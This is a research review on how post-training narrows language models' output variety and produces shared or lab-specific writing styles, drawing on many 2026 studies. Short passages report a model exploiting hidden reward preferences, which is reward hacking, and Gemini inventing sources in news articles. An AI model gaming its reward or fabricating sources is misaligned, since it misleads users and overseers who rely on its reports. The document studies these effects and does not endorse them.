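The HelpSteer result is good evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence of how much it narrows a model. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful. The regression also used the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula needs the sum over all the tokens in the answer. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 for the average is equivalent to only about 0.003 for the sum. With β = 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.03, not the 6.7 obtained by using 0.57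 directly. With β = 0.01 it would be about 1.3, and it could be much higher for answers of only a few tokens, such as a character's name, if raters have the same taste there. The example with three answers therefore illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate its size.

Models now do much of the rating, which raises the question of whether they pick up human raters' taste for the familiar. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small open models through post-training, testing them as writers of very short stories and as judges of the other family's stories. The models' writing became more predictable, mostly before preference tuning, but their judging hardly changed. No trained judge's preference for the more predictable of two stories rose by even one percentage point over its base model's, although the data can't rule out a rise of about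 five points for the most unequal pairs. This doesn't contradict the finding about human raters, but it suggests that a model can write predictably without having learned to prefer predictable writing.

### Would a different penalty keep the variety?

The penalty in the standard objective is a "reverse" KL divergence, which averages over the new model's answers. A "forward" KL divergence averages over the reference model's answers. Textbooks describe the reverse kind as mode-seeking, meaning that it settles on one peak of a distribution that has several, and the forward kind as covering all the peaks. This suggests that replacing the reverse kind with the forward kind would be an easy way to fix the narrowing.

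GX-Chen and colleagues argue that changing the kind of divergence won't prevent narrowing by itself. The textbook description of how the two kinds differ holds when the model is too simple to match the target, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks, so training with either divergence can bring it to the target. But the usual settings specify a target with only one peak.

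With a forward penalty, the optimal probability of an answer y is β × π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is slightly above the highest reward and chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This formula favours the top answer less strongly than the exponential does, but still heavily when β is small. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and their rewards are 1 and 0.9. With β = 0.001, the optimal model gives the better answer about 99.5% of the time under the forward penalty and practically always under the reverse penalty.

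Even when tuning could preserve two good answers, it does so only within a narrow range of β. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the reference model is about 6.7 times as likely to produce an answer with a reward of 0.75 as one with a reward of 1. After tuning, the two are equally likely only if β is about 0.13. At 0.15 the first is slightly more likely. At 0.10 the second is nearly twice as likely as the first, and at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely.

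When developers train a model on mathematics, every correct answer usually earns the same reward. The formula then keeps the relative probabilities of correct answers the same for any value of β, so if the reference model used one correct method 15 times as often as another, that method remains 15 times as likely.

GX-Chen and colleagues' correction, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward and leaves the penalty alone. It treats every answer above a chosen score as good and picks as an anchor, *z*, the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Each good answer then gets the reward

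r(z) + β × (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y))

so a good answer gets a larger bonus the less likely the reference model was to give it. In the formula for the optimum, the bonus exactly cancels the factor π_ref(y), and all good answers become equally likely. In the earlier example with 50%, 30% and 20%, the bonuses would be 0, 0.051 and 0.092 with β = 0.1, and each answer would end up with a third of the total.

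In one test, a small Qwen model earned the same reward for answering "1" or "2". With the ordinary objective, all but one of the training runs ended with the model giving only one of the two numbers, usually the 1 it had favoured from the start. With MARA, many runs kept a nearly even mix. In a test on creative questions, the ordinary methods left about 3.9 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, while the two versions of MARA left 4.1 and 4.6 and scored higher on a reward model not used in training. However, MARA did not improve the variety of meanings as measured by embeddings, which stayed below the starting model's level.

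Other researchers still blame the direction of the divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that choosing the divergence is a neglected way to preserve variety. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the collapse to reverse KL, which reinforces the first successful solution the model finds. Its method uses an approximation to forward KL, but it also builds a new target from the rewards of a group of sampled answers. If the method preserves variety, the new target may contribute as much as the direction, which would be compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' argument.

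Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the narrowing to a feedback loop during training. A model learns from the answers it samples, so an answer it already gives often receives more reinforcement than an equally good one it gives rarely. This makes the common answer more common, which brings it more reinforcement. In their idealised equations, this happens only when some other answers are worse, because if every answer earned the same reward, none would be above average and the model would not change.

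This account helps explain the test with "1" and "2". The formula for the optimum predicts that the model will keep its original mix of the two, since both earn the same reward, yet nearly every run lost one. The optimum is where training would settle if it went perfectly, and real training can narrow a model further on the way.

### From repetition to a recognisable style

All of this concerns answers to a single prompt, whereas a house style is a set of habits that recur across many prompts. Preference tuning can also produce such habits, because the same reward model scores the answers to every prompt.

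Suppose that 10% of the reference model's answers have bold headings, and that headings add 0.3 to the reward whatever the subject. About 57% of raters would then choose an answer with headings over an otherwise identical one without them. With β = 0.1, tuning raises the odds of headings from 1:9 to about 20:9, so 69% of the tuned model's answers have them. If people use headings about as often as the reference model did, the tuned model uses them about seven times as often as people do, across subjects.

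Reward models have biases of this kind. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, bold text and exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") among the features that can raise a score regardless of how helpful the answer is. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that raters choose longer answers slightly more often and that RLHF greatly amplifies this tendency. Reward models for image generators have their own biases.

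Typicality bias also makes a model's writing recognisable, by pushing it towards the most ordinary text. Human writers regularly make choices to which a language model assigns low probability, so writing that never includes one stands out after a few pages. This fits the even, predictable prose that many readers complain about, but not the overuse of rare words such as "tapestry", since sharpening makes unlikely choices even less likely. Either an earlier stage of training had already made such words common, or some part of the reward favoured them, as OpenAI's "Nerdy" reward favoured mentions of goblins.

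For the same reason, the formula can't predict which style will emerge. It multiplies what the reference model already does by what the reward favours, and both differ between developers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics questions with short and padded versions of the answers. An older reward model scored the padded versions higher, while some of the best recent ones had overcorrected and scored them lower. The same training method could therefore produce a long-winded or a terse model, depending on the reward model. The names in machine-written stories also vary by model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Gemma often uses "Elara" and several other models often use "Elias". It also describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training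 data. Preference tuning might make such a name more frequent without being its original source.

More preference data won't remove the narrowing, because the training target itself is narrow. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) contrast this with supervised fine-tuning, whose target is the spread of the example answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models they tested on survey questions typically repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents. After training on enough of the respondents' answers, all four repeated themselves about as often as people.

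A larger β weakens the effect. With β = 1 in place of 0.1, the three equally good answers that began at 50%, 30% and 20% end at about 57%, 28% and 16%. If the reference model is evenly split between two answers, the one that 60% of raters prefer ends at 60%. But the model also learns less of what raters rightly prefer, such as correct and complete answers. Developers can also stop training before the model reaches the optimum. Xiao and colleagues accept that this reduces the bias but point out that it can't eliminate it, because the model has still been moving towards the same narrow target.

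## At which stage of training is variety lost, and can it be restored?

Preference tuning pushes a model towards a few favoured answers, but the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that comes before it may already have narrowed the model's range. Researchers can separate the two effects by testing copies of one model saved after each stage. In an early comparison, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested models after SFT against models that had also gone through RLHF, a form of preference tuning. According to Skobelev and colleagues' account of the study, RLHF made the models' summaries less varied in wording and meaning, but made no meaningful difference to variety when the models followed general instructions.

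### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared thirteen versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters, in much more detail. They tested each version on fifteen tasks, including summaries, stories, code, mathematics and contested questions of value, and collected sixteen answers to every prompt. They measured variety mainly by the average distance in meaning between those answers, computed from embeddings.

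The thirteen versions are a base model and three lines of models trained from it. Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer. They went through SFT on 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The Instruct line went through the same three stages but answers directly, and its examples came from more sources, including several versions of GPT. The RL-Zero line skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the fifteen tasks.

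| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its variety during SFT, before any preference tuning, so DPO had little left to remove. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early loss to the SFT examples, which came from only two models and so resembled one another.

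The −38 for Instruct needs some care because this line's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, rather than from the base model. At that point, the Think model had 38% of the base model's variety left. Training on the broader examples raised this to 62%, and DPO then removed nearly all of the gain. Both lines ended with a little over a third of the original variety, so the broader examples changed when the loss happened but hardly affected the final level.

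The RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's variety but were much less capable. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the finished Think model. How much variety they kept also depended on the reward. Models rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99%, and models rewarded for working code kept 88%.

The post-trained models lost variety of meaning. In the Think models' stories, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Sixteen stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for either finished model. A model acting as judge still preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, which gives developers a strong reason to accept the loss. The RL-Zero models kept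 nearly all the variety in their stories but won only about half of their comparisons.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on tasks with checkable answers, counting only the correct ones. Less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of coding problems, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on instructions about format. Stories have no correct answer, so this check cannot show how much of their lost variety was worth keeping.

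To test whether reasoning before answering caused the narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer immediately. Accuracy on mathematics and code fell by 18% to 32%, but variety barely changed, apart from a small rise in stories. The narrowing is therefore in the trained model itself, and users can't undo it by switching the reasoning off.

### How much of the blame belongs to the examples?

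The Olmo comparison can't isolate the effect of the examples, because the Think and Instruct lines also differ in their starting points and in how they answer. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* by training models on sets of about 200,000 short stories, divided evenly among 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in a model's own stories rose with the variety in its training set.

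Springer and colleagues found that variety fell as they added more narrow examples in supervised fine-tuning, because the model matched the examples more closely. Among Qwen and Llama models, larger base models produced more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training, the larger models generally produced less varied stories than the smaller ones.

Fine-tuning can also increase variety if the examples are varied enough. Besides the survey questions, Skobelev and colleagues tested models on programming problems. Before fine-tuning, two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did, and two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Training on human solutions moved all four towards the human level, reducing variety in the Qwen models and increasing it in the Gemma models.

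They also proved a limit on how far a model's variety can be from the human level. Answers from two people to the same question have some probability of matching, as do two answers from a model. These two probabilities differ by at most √KL(human‖model), so a divergence of 0.01 allows a difference of at most ten percentage points. SFT on human answers reduces this divergence, so with enough data the model's variety has to approach the human level.

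Fine-tuning on a small amount of data can reduce variety. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to the human level of variety on the surveys, but early in fine-tuning its answers to the American General Social Survey matched each other 2.2 times as often as people's did. After about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

The choice of method seems to matter less when the training data favour only one side. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions to train models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. With SFT, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics left out of the training. DPO and RLHF produced the same result, which the researchers call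 default collapse.

The models also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt told them to. This was mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view, not because they refused. Training them further only to recognise matching answers restored much of their ability to take the other side and left their default answers mostly unchanged. These experiments concern values, but a similar distinction between default and ability applies to prose. A model with a narrow default style may still be able to write differently on request, or it may have lost some of that ability too.

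A model can lose variety at one stage of training because it learns from another model that was already narrow. The two models that supplied the Think line's examples had been through post-training, as had the GPT versions that supplied some of Instruct's. If reinforcement learning or preference tuning had narrowed those models, Olmo could have inherited their narrowness through SFT. This makes it hard to rule out preference tuning as a cause by studying one family of models.

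### What preference tuning adds

For fiction, DPO appears to cause more of the loss of variety. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cut off 3,353 human stories partway through. Most came from *The New Yorker*, and the rest from writing workshops and a self-publishing website. Four versions of a larger Olmo model, with 32 billion parameters, each wrote five continuations of every opening. The versions were the base model and the models after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

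Li and colleagues compared continuations of the same *New Yorker* opening and found that SFT reduced the variation in style by only 17%. By the last two stages, it had fallen by about 60%. Across different stories, however, most of the fall came at SFT. The base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors', the SFT model's 0.84 times as much and the DPO model's about half as much. Part of the change at SFT may come from the prompts, since the base model received only the story, while the other versions were also instructed to continue it.

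Each of the first two stages also moved the style further from that of the human authors. On a measure of distance between sets of texts, the base model scored 0.25, the SFT model 0.41 and the DPO model 0.53. The base model scored low because its styles ranged so widely that they overlapped with the human ones, not because it wrote like a *New Yorker* author.

The final model wrote in much the same style whatever it was continuing. On the same measure, the human stories from different sources were up to 0.61 apart, while the model's continuations of them were at most 0.01 apart. Its writing also showed little strong feeling. For the *New Yorker* stories, about 20% of human sentences expressed conflict, compared with 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. Post-trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models were also less emotional than their base versions, although their style did not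 narrow as consistently.

Preference data may also be the source of particular words that models overuse. Juzek and Ward (2025) study the influence of human feedback on this overuse in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "clockmaker" and "librarian". These words are uncommon in published literature and in pretraining data, but they occur in preference data that all four developers probably used. Stories about lighthouses are rare even among the stories used in post-training, so a small amount of data seems to have had a large effect.

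*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about RLHF. Mahapatra counted 24 features, such as headings, bullet points and "delve into", in the output of base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and found no statistically significant differences between the two. Mahapatra's proposed explanation is that people mostly ask chatbots for explanations, and human explanations also contain more headings and lists than most writing does.

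Mahapatra compared only four pairs of models, two of them with RLHF, so the absence of a significant difference is weak evidence. In three pairs the instruction-tuned version overused the features more than the base model did, and the average increase was 373%. One Olmo model, which put headings in nearly every answer, accounts for most of that average. Four pairs that differ so much can neither establish nor rule out that post-training makes the style stronger. The explanation based on context could also be partly right, since a base model that continues a textbook will produce headings too.

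### Changing the sampling or the prompt

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to make a model's answers more varied, and it needs no retraining. It works badly, according to *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026), because a model's probabilities are often concentrated on a few acceptable next tokens, while the other acceptable ones are scattered among thousands that make no sense. GPT-5.5, for example, repeatedly names Valparaíso in Chile when a user asks for a random city. A higher temperature makes the other acceptable tokens more likely, but it does the same for the nonsensical ones.

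Software can discard all tokens below a cutoff, but this also removes acceptable ones, and the losses accumulate. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the acceptable continuations at each of twenty steps, only about 12% of the acceptable sequences remain. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved that even a cutoff that adapts at every step has this problem when good and bad tokens are mixed in the ranking. They found such mixing across models of different families and sizes, and larger models were only slightly better.

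The developer Rosmine measured repetition in a fine-tuned model's writing in the blog post *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (2026). At a temperature of 0.7, 53% of the model's texts had three sentences in a row that began with the same word, compared with 17% of human texts. At a temperature of 1.0, the model's rate fell to 16%, but 36% of its texts contained stray characters from other writing systems.

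Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed along with their account of typicality bias, changes the prompt instead. The user asks for several answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability, and can ask for unlikely ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this increases variety in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times. *Creative Priming* (2026) compared it with a method in which a separately trained model supplies a creative starting point for each answer. Verbalized sampling produced more varied answers on all four models tested, but its quality scores from a judge were lower than those for ordinary prompting, at 83.2 against 90.6 for GPT-5-nano and 85.2 against 89.7 for GPT-5.4. The other method did not lower the score, and combining the two gave the best balance of variety and quality.

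A simpler prompt asks for a list of all possible answers, without probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared this prompt with asking for one answer at a time. They scored each set of fifty answers by the total quality of the distinct ones, as a percentage of the highest possible total. Asking for a list raised the best model's score from 18.5% to 23.8%, but the answers got worse further down the list.

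Liu and colleagues also trained a program to choose the best of 18 models for each request. This raised the score to 26.3% but took two to three times as long, partly because the program often chose larger models. Perfect choices would have scored 33%, so even they would leave most of the possible variety unused.

Such methods help less with whole stories. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tested several, including one that showed each model all the earlier stories before it wrote the next. The models repeated themselves less, but their stories were still much more like one another than like human stories.

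### Training for variety

Developers can also reward variety during training, as the MARA correction to preference tuning does. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) proposes first training a model on a varied collection of creative writing, then rewarding it for variety. The first step weakens the model's ability to follow instructions, so developers apply a corrective change to its parameters and have to choose how much of that change to apply to restore the ability without losing the added variety.

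Mahapatra tried a more direct method, training small models from scratch with a bonus for spreading probability over more tokens. The largest bonus raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.28 to 0.80. But it also raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, from 48 to 787. At 787, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 787 equally likely tokens at every step. Mahapatra recommends this setting, but the smallest bonus seems a better compromise. It raised the share of distinct sequences to 0.41 and perplexity only to 54, and it brought the use of the 24 features closest to the human rate.

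A model can score higher on variety and still write stories that readers would find alike. The 2026 workshop paper *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that story openings and emotional arcs became less varied even in models trained with methods meant to preserve variety. Developers usually test such methods by comparing words or embeddings, which can differ between two stories that share the same kind of opening and emotional arc. According to a preliminary diagnosis, the loss of variety occurred because the model learned to exploit hidden preferences in the reward.

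Springer and colleagues kept more variety by separating what a model writes about from how it writes. During pretraining, they put short labels before each passage to describe its topic, place, characters and so on, so the model learned to produce a wide range of labels as well as text. In post-training, they taught the model to write good answers that fit given labels, but they did not train its predictions of the labels, so the labels' variety survived. The finished model first writes a set of labels and then an answer that fits them.

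When asked for a story beginning "Once upon a time", a model trained with ordinary SFT wrote about a girl named Alice with a heart as vast as the ocean. One of the labelled model's stories began with the labels "Baghdad" and "Mir Hussein". The largest base model scored 8.56 for variety in such stories. The same model scored 6.88 after ordinary SFT, and the labelled model scored 8.30, closing about 85% of the gap between them. The labelled model's average accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% after ordinary SFT.

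The main drawback is that the labels must be added during pretraining. When Springer and colleagues added them only in post-training, variety stayed close to the level of ordinary SFT. A developer therefore can't restore variety to an existing model this way, and another model has to label the pretraining text. The largest model in the study had 2.5 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the method would work at the scale of a commercial chatbot.

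### Training on human prose

Another approach is to train the model to write more like people. Skobelev and colleagues' results suggest that enough human examples will bring a model's variety to the human level, but they studied survey answers and short programs. Longer prose seems to be harder. Rosmine fine-tuned Qwen models on 185,000 web texts, and the largest still began sentences with "The" far more often than people do. An article involves hundreds of choices rather than the single choice in a survey answer, so small errors can accumulate. Rosmine also started from instruction-tuned models, so some habits may be left over from earlier training.

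Rosmine's solution, distribution fine-tuning, trains on the overall pattern of a model's outputs rather than on one example at a time. By Rosmine's figures, the distance in meaning between the model's texts and human ones was half that of the best results from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A judge choosing between a human text and the model's picked the model's 40% of the time, up from about 25%. Pangram, a commercial detector, scored a sample of 100 outputs as entirely human. However, 8.1% of the outputs contained non-English characters, compared with 0.1% of human texts. Rosmine offers the method as a service and has not published how it works, so other researchers can't yet repeat the test.

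*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides stronger evidence that the house style can be removed. The researchers had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and writers with graduate training in creative writing produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They then fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 of these authors, using that author's complete works.

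Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from models that had received only instructions and examples, 3% of those from the fine-tuned models, and none of the human passages. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the models' passages before the fine-tuning and 0% after it. Trained writers had strongly preferred the human passages, but after the fine-tuning they chose the model's for quality about 58% of the time, and general readers about 70%. Before the fine-tuning, trained writers had tended to dislike the passages that Pangram rated most machine-like, partly because of their clichés. The fine-tuning almost eliminated that effect of clichés.

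Fine-tuning and generation cost a median of $81 per author, and the results were not noticeably better for authors with more published text. Such a cheap change could hardly have removed the style if it were inherent in how language models work. Most of the style that Pangram detected must come from how developers train their default assistant, and in that sense developers choose it.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested only short passages, and a whole book would give a detector much more evidence. The detectors were not trained on the fine-tuned models' output, so one that was trained on it might still find recognisable habits. Each fine-tuned model also imitated only one author. A general assistant has to write everything from condolence letters to legal briefs, so its developer can't give it a single novelist's voice. To remove the house style, the developer would have to preserve many voices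 in one model, but post-training makes continuations of *New Yorker* fiction and self-published web stories almost identical in style.

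## Are different models converging on one style?

Post-training makes each model's writing more uniform, but models from different developers may still not write alike, because each developer could end up with its own narrow style. Readers would then have to learn to recognise each style separately, instead of learning one shared style.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang and colleagues made the best-known case for convergence in October 2025. They had 25 models answer each of 100 requests 50 times and found average embedding similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models. Repeated answers from the same model to the same request were even more similar, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

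Some of the answers overlapped word for word. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. When the 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

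Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced some of these measurements but dispute what they prove. Two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers grouped the answers by idea.

In the original study, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model passed that threshold, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas, so a real effect remains. But the result is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they resemble each other. The average scores between different models, 0.71 to 0.82, are at most about 0.1 above the typical score for two different ideas.

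Still, the river appeared in 80.5% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, and in 90.2% of an older set from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues shared with them. But weaving, supposedly the second major cluster, appeared in only 3.3% of the older set, behind the thief at 4.5%. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so time isn't a typical example.

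The missing human baseline is hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to gather human answers, but they suspected that most submissions came from language models, so they did not use the data.

Jiang and colleagues have since revised their wording. The caption that described "just two primary clusters" of metaphors now describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection". They also now say that answers to unrelated requests, which they originally used for comparison, are "not a matched baseline". They still mainly conclude that the effect is pronounced and that similarity between models is the more serious part of it.

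### The same word from a hundred models

Single words avoid the problem with embeddings, because two answers either match or they don't. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Models that avoided the favourite mostly agreed on the runner-up. Mustard, for example, made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. Oak was just as dominant without the instruction to answer in one word.

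This test has a human baseline for 20 of the categories, because researchers had already recorded which members people name. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of those categories. The models also tended to leave out people's second choices, such as "orange" and "tomato". This is the clearest evidence that models share defaults that people don't, although it concerns single words rather than prose.

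The models aren't simply repeating the most common words in their training text. "Potato" is more frequent in ordinary text than "carrot", yet only 4 of the 828 vegetables the models named were potatoes. Parikh calculated that if models chose among the answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer in each category would average 12% of the total, but it averaged 63%.

Models from separate laboratories may make similar choices because their base models already have similar preferences. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the format but did not mention time or rivers, and the model still developed clear favourite images for four of the five topics tested. When they added one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and used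 a river in 48% of its metaphors about time. It took five to seven copies of the sandwich example to change this. By contrast, one example of an image the model already favoured raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic.

This is compatible with the evidence that post-training reduces variety. The favourite may come from the base model, and post-training may then make it dominant. Parikh's results from models with published training stages fit this account, since supervised fine-tuning moved those models furthest towards the common answers. If this account is right, models from different laboratories can reach the same answers because they were trained on much the same web pages, without the laboratories copying each other. However, Fortier and colleagues tested fine-tuning on only one small model, and only with metaphors.

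### Stories with the same shape

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) looked for convergence in whole short stories. They took 10,272 human stories from published books and had a model infer a writing prompt from each one. Five models then each wrote a story from every prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. This gave 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words.

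Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models, also answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time. Russell and colleagues excluded the 47 questions about style and trained a program on the answers to the rest. The program scored 93.2% at telling human stories from generated ones, measured by macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight and penalises both missed stories and false alarms. It scored 68.4% at identifying the source of a story from six options, the five models and the human authors, where guessing would give 16.7%.

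The generated stories were told in similar ways. Their narrators explained the theme 77% of the time, compared with 52% for human stories, and 79% of the generated stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of the human ones. They also conveyed emotion through bodily sensations, such as a tightening chest, more than twice as often as human stories did.

Russell and colleagues also calculated each source's average position across all the narrative features. The models' averages were 4.3 units from each other and 6.6 units from the human average. Even the two least similar models were closer to each other than any model was to the human authors. Removing clichés and overwrought passages from a sample of Gemini's stories lowered the program's score for telling human from generated stories only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

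The models' stories still differed within this shared region. GPT used gossip to move the plot in 64% of its stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other sources. Claude's plots escalated the least, and Gemini set 88% of its stories in bleak surroundings. The program most often confused DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi with one another. Programs that read the full text, including its wording, scored at least 99.5% on the same six-way task, so the models were much easier to tell apart by wording than by plot.

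Some of the difference between the models' stories and the human ones may come from the prompts, since a premise alone does little to prompt a model to add the subplots and flashbacks that the original author planned. The human stories were also more varied as a group, but they came from many authors whom editors had selected, whereas each model is in effect one writer. The difference in variety therefore doesn't show that a model repeats itself more than a single novelist would.

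### Telling the models apart

Models had not fully converged on one style by early 2025, when Sun and colleagues showed that a program could tell which of five chatbots had written a text almost without error. In tests with four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3% on ordinary answers and 91.4% when the prompt forbade all formatting. Shuffling the words of each answer made little difference, which means that the models differ largely in which words they use. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the texts.

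The same program identified the base versions of the four smaller models 87.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so some of the differences exist before post-training. Models from one family are harder to tell apart, and the program was right only 59.8% of the time when choosing among four sizes of Qwen. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* likewise found that models tend to cluster by family when compared on 67 linguistic features.

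*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much of this signature survives rewriting. The study trained a program on answers from eight models, each from a different family. The program identified the right model 81% of the time, where chance is 12.5%. About half of the prompts came from Infinity-Chat, the collection that Jiang and colleagues built for the Hivemind study. When the program was trained on answers to other prompts and tested on answers to these, it was still right at least 81% of the time. The models can therefore usually be told apart by their answers to the kind of request that produced the Hivemind result.

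The researchers then had another model paraphrase every answer, and they cut words from both ends of the result and removed its formatting, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy fell to 56%, and to between 22% and 27% when the program had only 50 words of the altered text. The type of task mattered as much as the alterations. On unaltered text, the program was right about 95% of the time for arguments and advice, but only 36% of the time when the models had rewritten a text supplied by the user. Rewriting leaves a model few choices about content or structure, so it is much harder to tell which model polished an email than which one wrote an essay from scratch.

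These programs learned from thousands of labelled examples. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading language models could do without such training. In one test, they gave five models a single generated text and asked which model had written it, without offering a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 laboratories.

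Claude Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon did so for about 98%. On texts from the other eight laboratories, accuracy fell to 35% for Fable 5.2, 20% for Opus 5.5 and 12% for Argon. The other two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, were right for 59% and 29% of the texts from the three big laboratories and identified almost none from the other eight.

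The figures for the three big laboratories are recall, the share of their texts that a model correctly identified. The same models often attributed texts from smaller laboratories to Anthropic or OpenAI, so these figures don't make it almost certain that a text labelled "Claude" came from Claude.

None of the five could reliably name the exact version. Fable 5.2 named it correctly for 64% of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same laboratory. Yet Opus 5.5 recognised the laboratories behind GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both released after it. A laboratory's style must therefore partly carry over between releases, even though Druck found that fewer than half of the habits in two successive GPT models appeared in both.

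Desai and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers, and the three strongest gave largely the same reasons. They described GPT as hedging its claims and often using aphorisms, Claude as treating opposing views charitably and ending quietly, and Gemini as piling up adjectives and inventing sources for its news articles. They also mentioned punctuation, such as GPT's curly quotation marks and the spaces around Claude's dashes. These explanations may not reveal what determined the answers, but some agree with direct counts, including Druck's finding that Gemini overuses intensifiers. Rudnicka and Juzek's profiles also show lasting differences between families, such as GPT's avoidance of contractions.

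### How one laboratory's style reaches another

Distillation can carry a style from one laboratory to another, because the student model learns from the teacher model's whole answers, including their usual openings and punctuation. With enough training, a habit appears in the student's answers about as often as in its training examples. Suppose 40% of the examples come from a teacher that ends half its answers with a question, and 10% of the other examples end that way. The student will end about 26% of its answers with a question (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1). Later training can strengthen or remove the habit.

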